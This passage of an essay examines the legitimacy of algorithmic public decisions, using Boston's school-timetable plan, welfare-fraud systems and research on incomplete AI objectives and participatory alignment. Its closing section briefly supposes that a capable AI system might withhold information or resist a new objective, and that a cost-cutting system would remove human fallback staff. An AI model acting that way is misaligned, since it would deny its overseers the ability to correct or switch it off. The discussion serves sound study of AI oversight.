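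Under Estlund's standard, only reasonable objections count against a policy's legitimacy, however many people protest. One parent with a good objection may be enough, even though thousands of signatures on an unreasonable complaint would not be. If legitimacy required everyone's actual agreement, a single stubborn objector could make any government illegitimate. The standard also applies mainly to how a public body makes decisions, so losing a fair vote is not in itself a reasonable ground for rejecting the result.

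San Francisco's elected school board voted for neighbourhood-based school assignment over the option more parents had favoured. It chose between published options at a public meeting where parents spoke, so by a procedural standard the decision looks legitimate so far, despite its unpopularity. Anyone who judges legitimacy by results would have to wait until pupils enrol under the new system.

A formally fair procedure can also let a majority exploit a minority. Suppose 60 of a district's 100 schools vote to give all the 7:15 starts to the other 40. Scharpf (1998) argues in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* that majority rule is justified only if the majority's preferences include some concern for the minority's welfare. Constitutions add individual rights and independent courts in case the majority lacks that concern.

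Danaher prefers a mixed view, in which both results and procedure count. If only results mattered, officials could justify mistreating witnesses whenever it produced more accurate verdicts, and if only procedure mattered, they could justify a respectful process that reliably led to terrible decisions. The mixed view is the most plausible, but it gives no rule for cases where a good procedure and a good result conflict.

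### Reasons people can check

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks anyone who governs others must answer three questions: what they use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, derives a publicity requirement from the last two. In outline:

1. Power over other people threatens their freedom and equality unless its holders follow rules and have authorisation from the community.
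2. The community can't enforce the rules or withdraw its authorisation unless it can find out how officials make decisions.
3. Therefore, power is legitimate only if a reasonably competent citizen could determine that officials are using it properly.

Lazar illustrates the point with a town that appoints 100 litter wardens by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish. The warden can't prove the appointment, so the passer-by has no reason to obey, even though the town did appoint the warden.

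Australia's automated Robodebt scheme sent people thousands of demands to repay welfare benefits. Lazar points out that it relied on income averaging, which it should not have done. For example, a woman might earn $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging her income gives $500 for every week of the year, so she appears to have hidden $500 a week while on benefits, even though she reported her income correctly. People can see what is wrong with this rule once someone explains it to them.

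SyRI fails Lazar's test because its indicators were secret. Amsterdam's Smart Check was far more open, but the council representing welfare recipients opposed it anyway. Publicity lets people examine the reasons for a policy, but they may still find those reasons inadequate.

Danaher distinguishes systems that officials hide, like SyRI, from systems that nobody can follow even when all the details are public. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know that the aim is to save space, but they can't find anything without the computer. Danaher fears that public decisions could become just as hard to follow, and thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose.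 But he doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, because algorithms can bring better results and sometimes fairer treatment.

Boston's timetable had some of this opacity. Parents could read the district's goals, but a particular school got 7:15 because of the combined effect of choices about 125 schools. A tool like the one Ellen Goodman proposed could have shown them which other schools would have to move if theirs opened at 8:30, and at what cost. This would satisfy Lazar, who doesn't require an account of every technical step. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which cites work by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, similarly argues that officials must be able to connect a decision to the relevant facts and rules in a way that affected people can follow, or provide a credible substitute.

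One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that such patients can rely on trials, and on doctors who also want them to get better. Boston's bus routes resemble the drug, because families can see whether the bus arrives and the district wants it to arrive too. Fraud detection is different, because someone under suspicion can't easily test the system and has reason to doubt that the investigators are on their side.

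*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* challenges Danaher more directly, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. It adds that these obligations don't seem to apply to algorithms in the relevant sense. In the cases here, however, officials chose the system and remained responsible for it, so they still had those obligations.

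### Whether to treat protest as a verdict

If a lack of consent made Boston's new school timetable illegitimate, the old one was illegitimate too, because nobody had consented to it either. Even the families who accepted it in 1990 had been promised a rotation that never happened. High-school pupils who started before 7:30 every year had as much reason to object to an imposed timetable as the parents who protested in 2017.

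Many Boston parents had chosen a school knowing its hours and had planned their lives around them. This gives them a claim to fair warning and gradual change that a family choosing a school for the first time would not have. It doesn't mean they consented to the whole timetable, and families with few good options may not have had much choice.

The people at a protest may also not represent everyone affected. Suppose a new timetable affects 1,000 families, and 30% of the families it would harm attend a meeting, but only 2% of those it would benefit. The table compares a plan that benefits most families with one that harms most of them.

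| | Families who gain | Families who lose | Supporters at the meeting | Opponents at the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that benefits most | 700 | 300 | 14 | 90 |
| Plan that harms most | 300 | 700 | 6 | 210 |

Opponents make up 87% of the first meeting and 97% of the second. An official at either meeting would conclude that hardly anyone wanted the plan. The number of opponents is more informative than their share, but only if the official knows how likely people who lose from the plan are to attend.

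Some philosophers also doubt that wider participation is the right remedy. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people more deeply in more decisions about AI, from design to use. He would leave this work to existing political institutions, and worries about adding another layer of bureaucracy. It is also hard to say who should take part. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that eight common arguments against democratizing AI look plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks.

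Himmelreich's position is persuasive for school timetables. Elected bodies exist to weigh protesters' claims against those of people who stay at home, and officials who give way to every protest reward the best-organised groups. But an institution can do this weighing only if it considers the actual decision. Boston's appointed School Committee voted unanimously, but its vote could not settle whether the gains for teenagers justified a 7:15 start for five-year-olds at particular schools, because nobody had put that question to it. When elected city councillors threatened to vote against the school budget, they were doing what Himmelreich wants existing institutions to do.

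The strongest argument against the legitimacy of Boston's timetable is that the district was about to impose large burdens on some families, and no public body had weighed those burdens against the benefits. This argument would hold even if no parents had protested, but without their protests the problem might never have come to light.

For this reason, officials should treat a protest more like testimony than a vote. A mother who explains that she will have to leave her job if school ends at 1:55 has told them something true about the plan, even if everybody else in the city likes it. To learn how many families are in her position, they would need a survey that reaches the people who don't come to meetings.

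### What people had agreed to

Parents could agree that teenagers should sleep later without agreeing to the Boston plan's timetable, though a supporter of the plan might argue otherwise. Other timetables would also have let teenagers sleep later, and people can want something without wanting it whatever it requires of them. A mother might accept a start 15 minutes earlier for her six-year-old so that older pupils could sleep, but refuse one two hours earlier.

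People who agree to a procedure commit themselves to accepting its result if it is run fairly. Scharpf cites the Roman legal maxim that someone who consents to a thing can't claim damages for it. If three families agree to draw lots for two places, the family that loses can complain if somebody rigged the draw, but not merely because it lost. Boston families had not agreed to a procedure in this way.

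Agreement to a procedure means less when people can't refuse. San Francisco parents who rank schools have taken part in the assignment system, but a family that can't afford a private school has to use it. Ranking schools gives parents some influence over the result, but it doesn't show that they accept the rules.

Consent is clearest when people agree to a particular outcome, but a district can rarely get that from everyone. Consent also has to be informed. Lazar compares a community that authorises officials to act in secret to a person who agrees to something without knowing what it is, and doubts that either kind of consent makes the act permissible. People also need to know what officials are doing to be able to withdraw their consent. Boston's parents could not give or refuse informed consent to their schools' hours until they had seen the timetable, and by then the district was treating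 the hours as nearly final.

### Who should be able to refuse

If the whole city could vote on school start times, taxpayers who would save a few dollars a year could outvote the parents who would lose their childcare. Limiting the vote to those affected is fairer, but someone would have to decide who counts as affected. Bus drivers, teachers and employers all have some stake in school hours. So do students, and the teenagers who would gain might still outnumber the younger children who would lose.

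Another possibility is to let the group that a timetable would leave worst off refuse it, since that group has the strongest complaint. This right needs a fixed threshold, because every timetable, including the present one, leaves some group worst off, and if that group could always refuse, a district would have no timetable left. The threshold could be a rule that no school with many medically fragile pupils may open before 8:00. Families at those schools could then refuse a 7:15 start however much money it saved, but nobody could refuse a timetable merely because they disliked their hours.

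The table compares four ways to refuse a plan.

| Method | Who uses it | Power over the plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Each group that holds one | Can block it | A few people can stop a plan that helps many |
| Advisory council | Representatives of those affected | Can only advise | Officials can ignore it |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents chosen by lot | Usually only recommends | May include few of the worst affected |
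| Appeal | Individuals | Can change one result | Leaves the rest of the plan as it is |

A veto gives the strongest protection and is the easiest to overuse. If each of 125 schools had a veto and a 95% chance of accepting a given timetable, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.95¹²⁵, or about one in 600. Scharpf argues that more vetoes prevent abuses of power but also reduce a government's ability to act. He warns that when people's interests conflict, the search for agreement may block every effective solution. Vetoes also favour the existing arrangement, however unfair. They make most sense for protecting basic rights, as when the court in The Hague stopped SyRI.

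Governments can overrule advisory councils, as Amsterdam did when it continued with Smart Check against the advice of the council representing welfare recipients. The city could have given that council more influence without a veto, for instance by requiring elected councillors to answer its objections and vote before the pilot began. Welfare recipients would still not have made the final decision, but officials would have needed a public vote to go ahead.

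A citizens' assembly brings together a random sample of residents to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. This helps include people who would gain from a policy but stay silent, because they are as likely to be invited as anyone else. But it can miss small groups. If a plan would badly harm 2% of families, an assembly of 50 randomly chosen parents has a 36% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for these families if they know which families would be harmed, which in Boston required a draft timetable.

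Appeals work well for errors and unusual hardships. They can't do much about a fault in the formula itself, and they come too late if the harm is immediate, as it was for English pupils about to lose university places. An appeal would also be pointless if officials decided it by running the same formula again.

Granting one family's appeal against a school timetable can create a problem for another family. If Boston had moved the Henderson School out of the 7:15 slot, it might have had to put another school there or pay for more buses. Parents at any school moved into that slot would also need a hearing.

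## What the cases imply for giving objectives to AI systems

Boston's objective function gave no weight to disruption, so the algorithm would have chosen a schedule that saved a single bus no matter how much disruption it caused. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that a machine with an incomplete objective can leave people worse off than if it had done nothing.

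### What happens to the things an objective omits

In their model, a machine acts for one person who values several things. The proof assumes that:

- the person is always better off with more of any of these things, if the others stay the same;
- resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another;
- the objective counts some of the things and omits others;
- the machine keeps improving its score as far as its resources allow.

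If the machine settles on a final state, everything the objective omits will be at its lowest possible level. Until then, the machine could cut something omitted a little further and use the freed resources to raise its score. The result may do little harm if the lowest levels are tolerable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when optimisation is certain to cause serious harm. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one thing the objective omits must be able to fall a long way. For any given level of welfare, optimisation then ends below it if the omitted thing can fall far enough.

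A hypothetical school district has 100 hours of staff time a week to divide between tutoring and before-school care. Families value both, and the benefit of each is the square root of its hours, so each extra hour is worth less than the one before. The district tells an AI system to maximise tutoring and doesn't mention care.

| Hours of tutoring | Hours of care | Benefit of tutoring | Benefit of care | Total benefit |
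|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 36 | 64 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The system's score rises at every step, but the total benefit peaks at 50 hours of tutoring and ends lower than it began. The incomplete objective works well at first, so the omission is easy to miss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they put only two of these in the objective. The total benefit eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two they choose.

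### How well the theorem fits Boston

The seventeen Boston schools that would have opened at least two hours earlier resemble the bottom row of the table. The algorithm would favor a two-hour change over a one-hour change even if the longer change improved its score only slightly.

The algorithm's objective also didn't penalize pointless changes. Much of the disruption in Banerjee and Smilowitz's tests saved no buses, whereas the machine in the theorem at least gains something from the resources it takes.

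The comparison fails in other ways. The theorem describes a machine that keeps optimising, whereas Boston would have changed its timetable once, and school start times can move only within a morning. The theorem also concerns one person, for whom "worse off" has a clear meaning. In Boston, teenagers would have gained and younger children would have lost, so the theorem can't be used to determine whether the city as a whole would have been worse off. The superintendent also withdrew the plan before anybody's hours changed. Still, the Boston case shows that a single round of optimisation can be enough to impose large losses on people if the objective omits something they value.

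One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to make the machine leave unchanged whatever its objective omits. This is hard when nobody has a list of the omissions, but a penalty for changing a school's hours would have given some protection to childcare, jobs and medical routines, even if nobody at the district had thought of them. It would also have protected the existing advantage of richer neighbourhoods, whose elementary schools started later.

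### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that an AI system's objective is incomplete in the way a contract is. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday, for example, probably doesn't mention hurricanes. Designers of AI systems can't think of everything either, and some of what they do think of would take too much work to specify or is too hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

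The main example is a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. One day a vase is in the way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because, if she broke it, she would expect to pay for the damage, harm her reputation or feel ashamed. Courts and shared norms supply the term missing from her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term, so it knocks the vase over.

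Adding "never break a vase" to the objective would not be enough, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict what a community would condemn in the circumstances. That is more practical now than in 2018, because language models trained on human writing can often predict what people will object to. A model asked to review Boston's draft might well have flagged the 1:55 dismissals as a childcare problem, but it could not have predicted that one girl at the Henderson School needed almost two hours to get ready in the morning.

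But Boston's school district staff knew the same norms as everyone else and still published the timetable. People can use shared norms to fill a gap in an objective only if they look for the gap, and with 125 schools it is easy to look only at the totals.

Contract theory also suggests pursuing a measurable goal less aggressively when something else important can't be measured. For example, it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because the reward could draw effort away from creative work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on misspecified objectives, places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among proposals to limit optimisation in this way. Boston did something similar when it cut fewer buses than its algorithm had shown was possible.

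### Letting models of people vote

Other researchers have tried to write better objectives by involving the people affected. One test of each proposal is whether it would have revealed the Boston families' objections before the district published the timetable.

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. Its dispatchers chose who received each donation, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 23 staff members, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations to design an algorithm for choosing recipients.

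Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. A program learned from these choices how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Ten of the 15 participants who completed the process preferred the learned model to their own rules, and five preferred their own.

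For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda rule then combines the rankings by awarding points for each place. With ten recipients, first place earns nine points, second place eight, and so on down to zero. On average, participants gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations.

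| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Inequality of donations (Gini index; 0 is perfect equality, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poorer areas without making journeys longer. The simulation doesn't show how the organisations would have reacted to the new allocations.

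Asking parents to compare specific cases could have helped in Boston. One of the charity's staff favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she chose between particular recipients. Similarly, parents who supported later high-school starts in general might have answered differently if the district had asked them to choose between two complete timetables.

However, the learned models can weigh only the factors they are given. Lee and colleagues chose factors from earlier interviews, keeping those that people mentioned often and that had reliable data. Interviews with parents of young children would almost certainly have brought up childcare, but its cost might have been left out for lack of reliable data, and the voting would not have revealed that it mattered.

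The people who eat the donated food didn't take part in designing the algorithm. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them, partly because the charity had no contact details for the people themselves. If Boston had used a similar process and relied on principals to speak for parents, it could have missed much of what parents cared about.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (June 2026) extends the idea to AI systems built from components that different stakeholders contribute. It suggests that the components could vote, as in WeBuildAI, but the researchers have not tried this. They also ran the systems themselves.

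### Choosing a rule for conflicting feedback

Developers of language models also have to combine conflicting opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a program learns to predict their choices, and developers train the model to produce answers that the program scores highly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that some standard versions of this method implicitly use the Borda rule, and argues that developers should choose a rule deliberately.

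The choice can decide the result. Suppose 23 parents rank three timetables as follows (the numbers come from an example by Conitzer and colleagues).

| Parents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda rule, timetable C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff first removes C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares two timetables at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These wins form a cycle, so the method ignores the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B comes first.

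The Borda rule has another weakness that matters when a computer can produce thousands of similar timetables. Suppose 60 parents prefer an early timetable and 40 prefer a late one, so the early one wins. The district then adds a second late timetable that everybody likes slightly less than the first. The early timetable gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, but the original late one gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 and wins. Whoever chooses the timetables on the ballot can therefore change the result even when parents' preferences stay the same.

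*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 review, covers newer proofs of when methods for learning from human feedback violate desirable properties of this kind. These results help developers avoid bad rules, but no voting rule can reveal an objection that the ballot gives people no way to express. Even a perfect method of combining the answers to Boston's survey would have missed the disruption caused by changing start times, because the survey didn't ask about it. A vote on complete timetables would have revealed the objection, because families would have had to see the timetables before voting.

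### Asking the public for principles

Anthropic trains its language model Claude partly with a constitution, a written set of principles for the model's behaviour. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had the public write one by asking 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 proposals remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable ones.

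The researchers sorted the participants by how they voted, which produced two groups, and gave each proposal a score:

score = share of the first group that agrees × share of the second group that agrees.

Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second, and 98% of the first and 60% of the second agree with a proposal. Overall support is 85%, but the score is only 0.59. The proposal would miss the 0.723 cut-off because of doubts in the smaller group.

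*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a May 2026 article, still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The description is partly fair, because the method protects only groups large enough to be detected in the voting. Parents of medically fragile children in Boston would probably have been too few to form their own group.

The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's on all nine dimensions tested, and did about as well in language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether it followed its principles. *C3AI*, a 2025 paper on writing such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows any particular principle.

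This method would probably have missed the objection in Boston. Participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave, just as Boston residents had mostly agreed about the goals for school start times. "Let teenagers sleep later" and "avoid disrupting families" might both have passed easily. Huang and colleagues let the model decide what to do when principles conflict, but Boston families rejected the district's way of settling such a conflict.

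### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. People's preferences change and adapt to what is available, and people can't always put their values on a single scale. Some San Francisco parents, for example, may have come to prefer their new start times only after living with them, and it isn't obvious whether a district should satisfy the earlier preference or the later one.

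They propose instead that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, which the people with a stake in it would negotiate. A good assistant, for instance, admits when it is unsure what somebody wants and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. They accept a single score for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value for another, such as buying groceries. Drawing bus routes is nearly such a task, unlike deciding whether five-year-olds should start school at 7:15.

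The standards for a system that sets school hours could require it to report the largest loss at any school, list the effects it had not modelled, and wait until families had commented on a draft before recommending a timetable. These rules would very likely have exposed the objection in Boston. But the proposal is a philosophical argument that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have not tested on a public policy. Vague standards could also fail as Boston's goals did, because people can agree that a system should be considerate to families and still disagree about which families should start at 7:15.

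Two studies from 2026 address who should negotiate such standards, and when. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* describes how researchers mapped a municipal algorithm with city staff, ombudsmen and civil-society groups. Ombudsmen are a sensible choice because they help protect people from harm by public services, but they still speak on other people's behalf. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) draw on Detroit's food sovereignty movement in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*. They argue that the usual ways of governing technology give marginalised communities little power until after harm has occurred. In Boston, meeting earlier with parents of special-education pupils to discuss a draft might have spared the Henderson School its 7:15 start.

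Inviting people earlier helps only if their answers can change something. *The Right to AI*, a 2025 paper on public participation in AI, warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may tire people out. In Boston, another meeting about general priorities would probably have added little.

### Keeping the ability to withdraw a decision

None of these methods can guarantee that an objective is complete, so it matters whether people can change course later. Boston's district could change course, which limited the harm to some evenings of protest in December.

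Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this ability to their model. At regular intervals, a person can let the machine continue, change its objective or switch it off. If the person knows nothing about how the machine will pursue its objective, they can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately, which also rules out any gain. The person can do better if the machine wastes nothing and its objective covers what matters most at the moment. Small changes are then safe, but the machine must not change the world faster than people can react.

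Suppose the AI system in the tutoring example moves another ten hours from before-school care to tutoring each week. If the school board reviews the system after four weeks, tutoring will have reached 44 hours, which is close to the best possible division, and the board can stop the system there. If the board waits ten weeks, no before-school care will be left.

Continuous change can also hide a loss. Boston families saw the whole change at once and protested. A system that moved a school's start time by five minutes a month would move it by two hours in two years, and families would never face a single change large enough to protest about. Gradual change can be kinder, as Michelle Wu recognised when she proposed phasing in the new times, but under her plan families would have known where the changes would end.

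Scale also makes protest harder. Boston's parents could organise at the school gate because the plan affected most schools at once. A system that makes thousands of separate decisions about individuals may harm as many people without their knowing about each other.

People also need information to use their power. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. Louisville's school board had formal authority over start times, but its staff had not made clear that its vote on school assignment would change those times. An AI system whose decisions nobody can understand would widen the gap between formal and real authority. A sufficiently capable system might withhold information or resist a new objective, because the change would lower its score on the old objective.

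Finally, officials need a working alternative to return to when they drop an algorithm. Boston still had its old timetable, and Amsterdam still employed the caseworkers whom Smart Check was meant to replace. San Francisco still assigns pupils with the algorithm its school board voted to replace, because it does not yet have another system in place. A government that gives such work to AI systems and lets its staff go would keep the right to switch the systems off, but would have nobody to take over. Keeping trained staff and a working alternative costs money every year, so a system told only to cut costs would tend to get rid of them.
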